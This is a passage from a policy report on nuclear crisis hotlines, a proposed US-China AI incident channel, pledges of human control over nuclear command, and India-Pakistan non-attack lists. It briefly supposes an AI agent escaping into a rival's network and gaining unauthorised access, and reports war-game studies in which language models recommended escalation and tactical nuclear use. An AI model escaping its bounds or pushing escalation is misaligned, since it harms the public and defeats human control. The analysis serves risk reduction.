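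Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, has questioned how dangerous the episode was. Russian commanders would have had little reason to start a nuclear war over a single missile, especially when relations with Washington were fairly good. Still, a notice sent weeks ahead had not prevented the alarm. A crew that has learned to expect notices may even find an unannounced launch more suspicious. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data on launches, but it never opened.

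Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to computer networks in June 2013. They allowed the risk reduction centres to carry questions about cyber incidents, opened a telephone line between senior security officials, and arranged for technical teams to exchange data on malicious software. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia not to interfere. It had already publicly accused Russia of stealing and leaking emails, so the message was more a threat than a report of an incident. The Russians replied noncommittally. No attack disrupted the vote count, but the leaks continued almost until election day, and nobody outside the Russian government knows whether the warning prevented anything worse.

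### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. It only arranged for officers to meet and talk about safety, whereas the American and Soviet navies' agreement set rules for captains and pilots. The two governments also agreed that year on a direct line between their presidents. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call from him for about a week.

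On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission. American diplomats and officers spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not take their calls. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days, and the two governments settled the matter through the American embassy in Beijing.

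The American and Chinese defence ministries set up a secure telephone link in 2008. Officials normally arrange calls in advance, so it suits planned conversations better than emergencies. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing broke off several military contacts. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a report from the South China Morning Post, describes this as a suspension of the hotline. China's announcement named talks between theatre commanders, policy talks and the maritime meetings, but not the telephone link. China still refused when the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023.

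Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, blames how the Chinese system makes decisions. In a January 2026 article for War on the Rocks, quoted by the news site AsiaOne, she writes that nobody in the system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". The rigid hierarchy also discourages junior officers from acting on their own in encounters with Americans. If she is right, the delay comes from waiting for permission, and a faster or more secure line would not shorten it.

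Beijing may instead be staying silent on purpose. Chinese officials have long complained that American ships and aircraft operate too close to China's coast, and American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared a crisis line to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver. After the balloon incident, the Chinese defence ministry said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. That suggests a deliberate refusal, although the ministry might have said the same to cover a slow decision. If the problem is hierarchy, standing permission to answer calls could solve it, but leaders who withhold contact as a punishment are unlikely to grant that permission.

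A channel can still help when both sides want to talk. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Milley told him that no attack was coming. On the afternoon of 10 May 2025, Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed that firing would stop within about an hour and a half. In each case both sides were willing to talk and already knew how to reach each other. An AI accident would be harder to handle, because one side would learn of it without warning and might already suspect hostile intent.

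A US-Chinese group on crisis communication met by video in October 2020, before military contacts broke down. Contacts resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, though UA.News describes use of the hotline since then as limited. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication and prevention. A working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Karras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the delegations. The Pentagon said they had discussed further channels and ways to exchange information promptly, but gave no details of any agreement.

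The memorandum is still unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to disagreement about it among Trump administration officials. The older maritime talks have been steadier. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), citing the Chinese defence ministry, reported that officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and settled the agenda for a 2027 meeting.

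### The AI incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to begin separate talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chow cites former American officials who argued that such talks would also give Washington a view of China's advances and weaknesses. The first session took place in September during trade negotiations, the Chinese commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents.

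The U.S. and Chinese descriptions differ mainly in vocabulary. The table relies on Berkowitz's account of the White House fact sheet in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and on the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
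| Purpose of the dialogue | To discuss risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

The difference in terms could affect which incidents the channel covers. The White House says the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", which would make the terms equivalent. But if American officials later apply the new term only to the most advanced models, the channel might not cover a fault in an ordinary program that sorts radar data, even though such a fault could be more dangerous in a nuclear crisis than a misbehaving chatbot.

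In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel through which the two governments would alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list testing or human judgment as subjects, so they may be items the US hopes to put on the agenda.

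Neither government has said publicly what would require it to send an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant interviewed by VOA, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a Chinese warning network without damaging anything would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would send duty officers too many notices about minor intrusions, while a high one would exclude early signs of trouble in a military network. The two governments could instead base the threshold on the system entered, and require an alert for any intrusion into nuclear command, however harmless it appears. But the government sending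 the alert might then have to reveal that it could identify the other's nuclear command networks.

The channel also needs people to run it, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. But the dialogue has grown out of trade talks, and its lead officials are Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, while the defence ministries run a separate working group on crisis communication. Unless the two governments connect these tracks, an alert about a military network could go to a finance ministry.

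A government can't warn its rival about an AI incident until the company involved reports it. Triolo says both countries would need domestic rules that make large AI developers report serious incidents. Existing rules were written for other purposes and set very different deadlines. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, but they cover attacks on the operator, not harm that its own AI does to others abroad.

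A useful alert might expose how a company's model works, which servers it used or how an intelligence agency detected the incident. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but will last only if the two sides can protect such information. Chan suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. A first message could also be very short. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, on which a government could report an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is valuable because officials could send it before they knew the cause, so the other government would hear from them sooner.

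Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries also lack a shared understanding of what to do after an alert. The 1971 agreement is a partial model because it requires the side whose weapon is involved to try immediately to make it harmless. An equivalent for AI could commit the country sending the alert to shut down the agent and the country receiving it to hold off retaliation for a fixed time, though neither government has publicly proposed this.

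It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it. After that meeting on 19 November, Trump said he and Xi both saw value in at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent later described an oral understanding about human control of military AI, but no written statement from the summit contains it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted.

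*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published by the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that both sides had formally confirmed a session for 27 November and that preparations were under way in the trade talks. Neither government is known to have announced that date or to have published an account of a session since. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month, which fits UDN's date but does not confirm it. The governments may have met quietly or let the deadline pass. There is no public sign that the incident channel has begun operating.

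### False and manipulative warnings

If the channel opens, each side will have to consider that the other may use it to lie. A government that had deliberately sent an agent into a rival's network could call the intrusion an accident when defenders found it. A government could also report a fake malfunction to see how the rival reacts, or send so many minor alerts that the rival's staff stop reading them closely. As with the friendly gestures Kydd analyses, the receiver learns very little from a message that an attacker would send as readily as an honest government.

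An honest sender can make its message more convincing by including details that would hurt an attacker. If an American company's AI agent had escaped into a Chinese network, the company could share the addresses of the machines the agent used, the weakness it exploited and the accounts it took over. Chinese technicians could check these details and remove the agent. A spy agency running a deliberate operation would lose its access by sending the same information, although it might give up one route and keep another. But the more a message helps the receiver, the more it reveals about the sender's technology, so a sender that wants to protect its secrets has a reason to withhold the details that would make it believable.

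Outsiders can send false messages as well. On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a hoaxer telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Software that imitates voices has since made such calls much easier to fake. A dedicated, encrypted and regularly tested line is good protection, because an official who receives a threat by ordinary telephone can use it to check with the real counterpart before acting, provided somebody answers.

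## Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

An official can check with a rival before acting only if a person, not a program, controls the next step. Since 2022, several nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use, but these similar-sounding promises cover different decisions.

| Text | What it covers | Who made the promise | What it leaves open |
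|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and American statement, July 2022 | All actions "critical" to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use | The three governments | Which actions are critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China, in separate summaries | Warning, analysis, planning and the sending of orders |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | "Relevant weapon systems" | China, as a position for all states | Which systems are relevant, and whether nuclear ones are among them |
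| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Entire nuclear command, control and communications systems | Nobody is legally bound; the Assembly addresses nuclear-weapon states | The meaning of control and oversight |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "Major" military operations | The United States and China, on Scott Bessent's account | The meaning of "major", and any written text |

### The wording

France, Britain and the United States made the broadest promise in a working paper for the 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" means that the promise covers the warnings and analyses behind an order as well as the order itself. But each government judges for itself which actions are critical, and a technician who watches a program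 run might count as human involvement. The American nuclear posture review of October 2022 extended the promise to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

American diplomats tried to spread this formula. They put it in the first version of the Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, but the final version that November did not include it. In September 2024, about sixty countries endorsed nearly the same words at a summit on military AI in Seoul. China attended the summit but did not endorse them.

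Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower statement in Lima two months later. The White House reported that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Under that wording, a program could still assess an attack, rank the targets and recommend a strike, as long as a person gave the order. The two leaders affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising to meet it, and they signed nothing. Biden left office in January.

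China's 2025 white paper is even vaguer, using the phrase "relevant weapon systems". A missile is plainly a weapon system, but a warning radar or a planning program may not be, so the phrase could exclude the software most likely to mislead a leader.

The understanding of November 2026 rests on a television interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He added that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding would extend beyond the Lima sentence to conventional operations, where armies already use far more AI. A nuclear strike would surely count as major, though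 Bessent did not mention one.

However, he described a machine making the decision with a person merely involved, whereas Biden and Xi spoke of human control. He may have been speaking loosely, but nobody can tell without an agreed text. Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that he did not say clearly whether the two sides had a written mechanism or a schedule for further talks.

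### Why the nuclear-armed states rejected resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, joined by Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

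In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that can start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks these states to report voluntarily to international forums on what they have done. Such resolutions are not legally binding. In treaty language, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means only the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could claim that these requests are not addressed to them.

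France, Britain and the United States thus opposed a demand that closely resembles their own promise. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, they objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and repeated their 2022 formula almost word for word. Because the Trump administration joined this statement, it is good evidence that the American promise still stood after Biden left office.

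Their objection has some basis. The preamble mentions AI's benefits for verifying disarmament and for reducing risk in support of it, but not for early warning or command. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but also thought the text could have explained better how AI might help prevent nuclear war. Its delegate added that the text did not address what human control specifically requires in the nuclear field.

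Russia said it was too early for the Assembly to take up the subject because the nuclear-armed states had not yet discussed it among themselves, according to a commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. China gave reasons similar to those of the other recognised nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored nuclear dangers from AI outside command systems, and differences in how states run those systems and how much they disclose. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list Israel or North Korea among the states that explained their votes. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it would be difficult for it to publish rules for controlling them.

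These explanations probably leave something out. The resolution applies to whole systems, including programs that route messages or check a radar for faults. A government that published a policy on all of these systems would have to answer questions about it. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records that Mexico, which led the drafting, had assured the committee that the text created no new process and had no budgetary implications. Even so, eight states voted against the paragraph that put the subject on the next year's agenda. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-armed states wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct.

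The United States also objected more broadly to UN work on AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The American delegation called the new resolution a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". Better wording on the benefits of AI might therefore have won over Japan, but probably not the United States.

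The subject was on the provisional agenda again for autumn 2026. On 19 October India told the committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the Lima sentence, this statement covers only the final decision, not the rest of the system. It is unclear whether the committee then voted on a second resolution.

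### Russia and Perimeter

Russia has made no comparable promise. The closest it has come is General Karakaev's guarded remark in 2024. Russia also inherited Perimeter, the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear launch, which the Soviet Union tested in November 1984 and put into service the following year. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders before they could order it.

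Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it, the American analyst Bruce Blair, who described it publicly in 1993, and David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). On their account, the leadership could activate it during a crisis. Sensors then monitored for the flashes, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, a small crew in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers also considered a version without a crew, but Hoffman writes that the Soviet side decided against it.

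Because Perimeter has a human crew, it would satisfy Biden and Xi's wording. But these officers would know little beyond the sensor readings and have nobody to ask. Yarynich nevertheless thought the system made accidental war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to find out whether an alarm was real instead of launching on warning. His argument depends on leaders trusting the system enough to wait, and on the system never registering some other disaster as an attack.

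Karakaev said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Nobody outside Russia can say how much human control the current version retains. In July 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online argument with Trump, who announced the next day that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines.

American diplomats complained to the UN committee in November 2025 that Russia had just tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. A person would order the launch, but the drone might then travel on its own for a day or more. The 2022 promise arguably covers that journey because it includes the word "executing", but Russia is not a party to it.

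### A human decision on a machine's picture

Before a leader decides, software may have chosen which signals to pass on, combined them and estimated how likely an attack is. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams", as quoted in Kimball's July speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). His statement is consistent with a promise that the president alone decides.

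Petrov's handling of the false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows how human judgment can help. Shortly after midnight, Soviet satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in a bunker south of Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

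Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it, and the ground radars had detected nothing. All of these reasons came from outside the satellite system. He was also an engineer who had helped write its operating instructions, and he later suggested that colleagues with a purely military training might have reported an attack. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for the radars too, so popular accounts go too far when they credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war, as they often do.

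An early-warning officer today might see one combined assessment instead of separate reports from satellites and radars. This could be more accurate on most days but would remove an independent check. Suppose satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would be wrong on the same day only once in a million days. If a single program interprets both feeds, and one error makes it wrongly find an attack in both on one day in 10,000, false agreement becomes about a hundred times more common.

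Automation bias makes such a mistake harder to catch. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the bias in students doing a simulated flight task, some of whom had a computer aid that was nearly always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice that other instruments contradicted, users followed the advice in about 65% of cases.

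Students in a simulator have less training than missile-warning crews and much less at stake. Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that officers could go through a dangerous period of overconfidence as they get used to such tools.

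In war, trained crews have trusted computers that were wrong and have also misreported what correct ones showed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew could have held fire, but a British inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and to trust the system. In July 1988, the computers of the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly tracked an Iranian airliner as it climbed, but crew members under great stress reported that it was descending towards them. The ship shot it down, killing 290 people. Requiring a person to decide therefore does not by itself ensure that the decision is based on the right information.

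### Experiments on automated threats and simulated crises

A government might also give up human control on purpose, to make its nuclear threats more credible. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because the leader who made it would have strong reasons to back down. If a machine will launch automatically, the leader no longer has that choice. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this reasoning in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). They ran one survey experiment on British members of parliament and two on samples of the British public, using a fictional crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. Respondents read different versions of a Russian nuclear threat, some with an automated launch system. The automated threat could make nuclear use seem more credible than the other versions did, and could make respondents more willing to back down.

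These were answers to a written scenario, given without time pressure, secret intelligence or responsibility for the outcome. They cannot show how a prime minister would behave, or whether any government would accept the danger of building such a system. The experiments also did not test a machine, so they give no estimate of how often one would fail. A threat of this kind also works only if the rival knows about the system and believes in it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Still, the results suggest why a government might one day want to break a promise of human control.

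Experiments with language models concern the advice a leader might receive. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models announced their intentions and chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. They rarely launched all-out attacks, but no model ever chose to give in, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

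Payne designed the scenarios and the menu of actions, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game to be won, so the 95% figure does not estimate how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. No government is known to be planning to give a chatbot the leader's role, and in a real crisis advisers could reject its proposals. The effect of the deadline deserves more attention, because a decision to launch on warning must be made very quickly. A model that gave moderate advice in unhurried tests might give different advice in a real crisis with little time to decide.

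Other work suggests that the choice of model and its setup make a large difference. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often gave less aggressive advice for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

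In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter adapted an earlier war game in which models had escalated, making two simple, non-technical changes that substantially reduced escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. But other small changes could presumably make a model escalate more, so a general could learn little from a good test result if his staff had configured the system differently. None of these experiments tested trained nuclear crews working with a model in a replica of a real command system, so they don't show how often officers would catch bad advice.

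### A restatement or the start of a norm

The promise of human control can be read as merely restating what governments were already doing. No nuclear-armed state has announced a plan to let AI order a launch, so a promise not to do so seems to require no sacrifice and, by Kydd's test, reveals almost nothing about intentions. The wording between Washington and Beijing has not become more exact over time either, since the sentence both governments published in 2024 is clearer than Bessent's 2026 account. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, argues that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit the effect of resolution 80/23.

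If Schwartz and Horowitz are right, however, a state that keeps the promise gives up a way of making its threats more credible. That sacrifice would make the promise more informative, provided a rival could check that the state was keeping it, which is hard with software.

The more hopeful reading is that a vague norm gives later negotiators something to define, as the Helsinki rules did for the delegates at Stockholm. The language of human control has already spread. The General Assembly quoted the Biden-Xi sentence and the French and British formula in a resolution that called for more such declarations. But repetition alone changes little. The five recognised nuclear powers declared in January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won, and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began to make nuclear threats. The leaders at Shenzhen made the same declaration in 2026.

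Mennesson and Harjani note that governments have yet to settle what human control means and what counts as oversight. The Petrov case suggests some answers. The United States and China could agree that no single program may interpret both satellite and radar warnings, or that officers must be able to see the original readings next to the software's summary. They could require a label on any assessment that a language model helped to write, in line with Shanahan's call for disclosure, and bar software from sending a launch order that no person has entered. These rules would restrict how each military builds its systems, so a government would find them harder to accept than the sentence agreed in Lima, and a rival would learn more from its acceptance.

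## Promises not to attack nuclear systems

Rules on warning data and launch software would govern how a state builds its own command system. Governments can also promise not to attack a rival's nuclear sites and systems, as India and Pakistan did in 1988.

### The India-Pakistan lists

India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities grew out of a fear of air raids. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor in Iraq, and Pakistan soon received intelligence reports that India might bomb the Pakistani uranium enrichment plant near Islamabad. Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in Vienna in 1983 that if India attacked, Pakistan would strike nuclear facilities in Mumbai, according to *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024). In December 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised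 not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their governments signed a written version in 1988, and it took effect in January 1991.

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces the one-page treaty, which bans each country from taking or encouraging "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other place that holds nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material, whether civil or military. Every 1 January, diplomats in New Delhi and Islamabad simultaneously exchange lists giving the latitude and longitude of their countries' sites.

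The lists are deliberately imprecise. Only the 1999 lists are public, and they gave positions in degrees and minutes but not seconds. Mehmood calculates that a listed site could lie anywhere within a circle three to six kilometres in radius. A six-kilometre radius gives an area of about 113 square kilometres (π × 6²). For some sensitive sites, the lists gave only the position of a nearby town. Military planners can therefore use the lists to avoid an area but cannot target a site precisely from them.

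India and Pakistan have never missed an annual exchange of their lists of nuclear installations. The exchanges continued after the Kargil war of 1999, in January 2002 when the two armies were massed along the border, and after the air strikes of 2019. On 1 January 2026 the governments exchanged lists for the 35th consecutive year, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), although relations were still frozen after the conflict of May 2025. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement the only bilateral one that the two countries have unfailingly carried out.

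Neither country is confirmed to have attacked the other's nuclear sites, but it is hard to know how much credit the agreement deserves. India did not bomb Pakistan's sites before 1988 either. Even without the agreement, a raid would invite retaliation and could spread radioactive material over large cities. The American analyst Toby Dalton argues that nuclear deterrence now protects the sites and that satellite images have made the lists obsolete. Mehmood answers that satellites can miss underground or camouflaged buildings, and that a commander now needs political permission to attack a nuclear site. He also presumes that both armies enter the coordinates into their weapons as places not to strike, but he has no direct evidence because war plans are secret.

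The agreement did not end Pakistan's fears. Early on 28 May 1998, hours before its first nuclear tests, Pakistan summoned the Indian high commissioner and warned against an attack on its nuclear sites. India replied that it stood by the agreement. Neither side can confirm that the other's list of sites is complete. Pakistan had wanted regular contacts to oversee the agreement, but India refused because it feared they would lead to inspections. Mehmood thinks each government may choose which sites to list. The text does not clearly support him, because it refers to a country's nuclear installations without exception. The ban also covers any site that fits the definition, listed or not, but pilots cannot deliberately avoid sites they do not know about.

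The fighting in May 2025 exposed a larger gap in the agreement between India and Pakistan, which protects reactors and fuel but not the systems through which leaders control nuclear weapons. On 10 May India struck the Nur Khan air base at Rawalpindi, a short distance from the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The strike probably did not breach the agreement, because a headquarters or a warning radar that holds no nuclear material falls outside its definition of a nuclear installation. Rumours also spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, but an Indian air marshal denied it, and the IAEA said it knew of no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility.

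### Satellites that check treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union came closer to protecting such systems in May 1972, when they signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear forces. Each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", meaning spy satellites and other equipment that monitored compliance from a distance. Each also promised not to deliberately hide its forces from this equipment.

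Both governments needed the satellites to count missiles because the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors at the time. An attack on a satellite would also have looked like an attempt to hide cheating. The pledge protected satellites only when they were used to check compliance with the treaty, so a satellite that detected missile launches or relayed orders had a weaker claim to protection unless it also checked compliance. The pledge did not ban anti-satellite weapons.

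Interference can be difficult to recognise. In 1975, intense infrared light from Soviet territory dazzled American early-warning satellites, and press reports suggested that the Soviet Union was testing lasers against them. American officials concluded that the light came from large fires along broken gas pipelines. They had time to investigate because the two countries were not in a crisis.

Later treaties repeated the pledge. New START was the last of them, and its expiry left American and Russian satellites with less legal protection. China has no comparable treaty with the United States.

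### When a conventional strike looks nuclear

A government that wanted to spare its rival's nuclear command system might have trouble doing so in a conventional war, because many satellites, radars and networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The nuclear analyst James Acton calls this entanglement. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) defines the term broadly as the interactions between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons and the systems that support them. Its examples show how an attack with a conventional purpose could alarm the target's owner.

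| Target | Conventional reason to attack | What the owner might fear |
|---|---|---|
| American early-warning satellites | To help regional missiles get past American defences | An attempt to open the way for a nuclear strike |
| Russian early-warning radars | To protect American satellites, which the radars can track | The start of an attack on Russia's nuclear forces |
| Chinese missile launchers | To stop conventional missile strikes | An attempt to destroy China's nuclear deterrent |
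| Submarines | To sink those that hunt ships | A hunt for the submarines that carry nuclear missiles |

Suppose China destroyed an American warning satellite so that its conventional missiles could reach a base in the Pacific. Officials in Washington would lose part of their view of Chinese launches and might conclude that a nuclear attack was next. Even if they did not, they might worry about losing the ability to find and destroy China's nuclear missiles later in the war. They could respond by attacking anti-satellite weapons deep inside China, which Beijing might take for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

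The United States and Russia have warned that attacks on command systems could lead to nuclear war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review threatened a possible nuclear response to such attacks. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces' response as one of the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

Some analysts think this danger is exaggerated. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* argues that the United States can plan to attack weapons that carry either nuclear or conventional warheads "without undue fear" of inadvertent escalation. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* notes that the major powers have used such weapons for decades without nuclear escalation. Most of those uses were against opponents that could not threaten the attacker's nuclear forces, so they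 are weak evidence about a war between the United States and China.

In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea. Ukrainian officials regarded such radars as a military threat to Ukraine, while American officials worried that Moscow would see the strike as an attack on its nuclear defences. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it knew that Ukraine had none and could not follow the raid with a nuclear strike. The same damage during a war with the United States would have alarmed Moscow much more.

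The raid also shows that a promise between two nuclear powers would not cover every potential attacker. Su and colleagues warn that AI could give states with limited technology, including those without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt an adversary's nuclear command system. An American promise to Russia or China would not bind those states.

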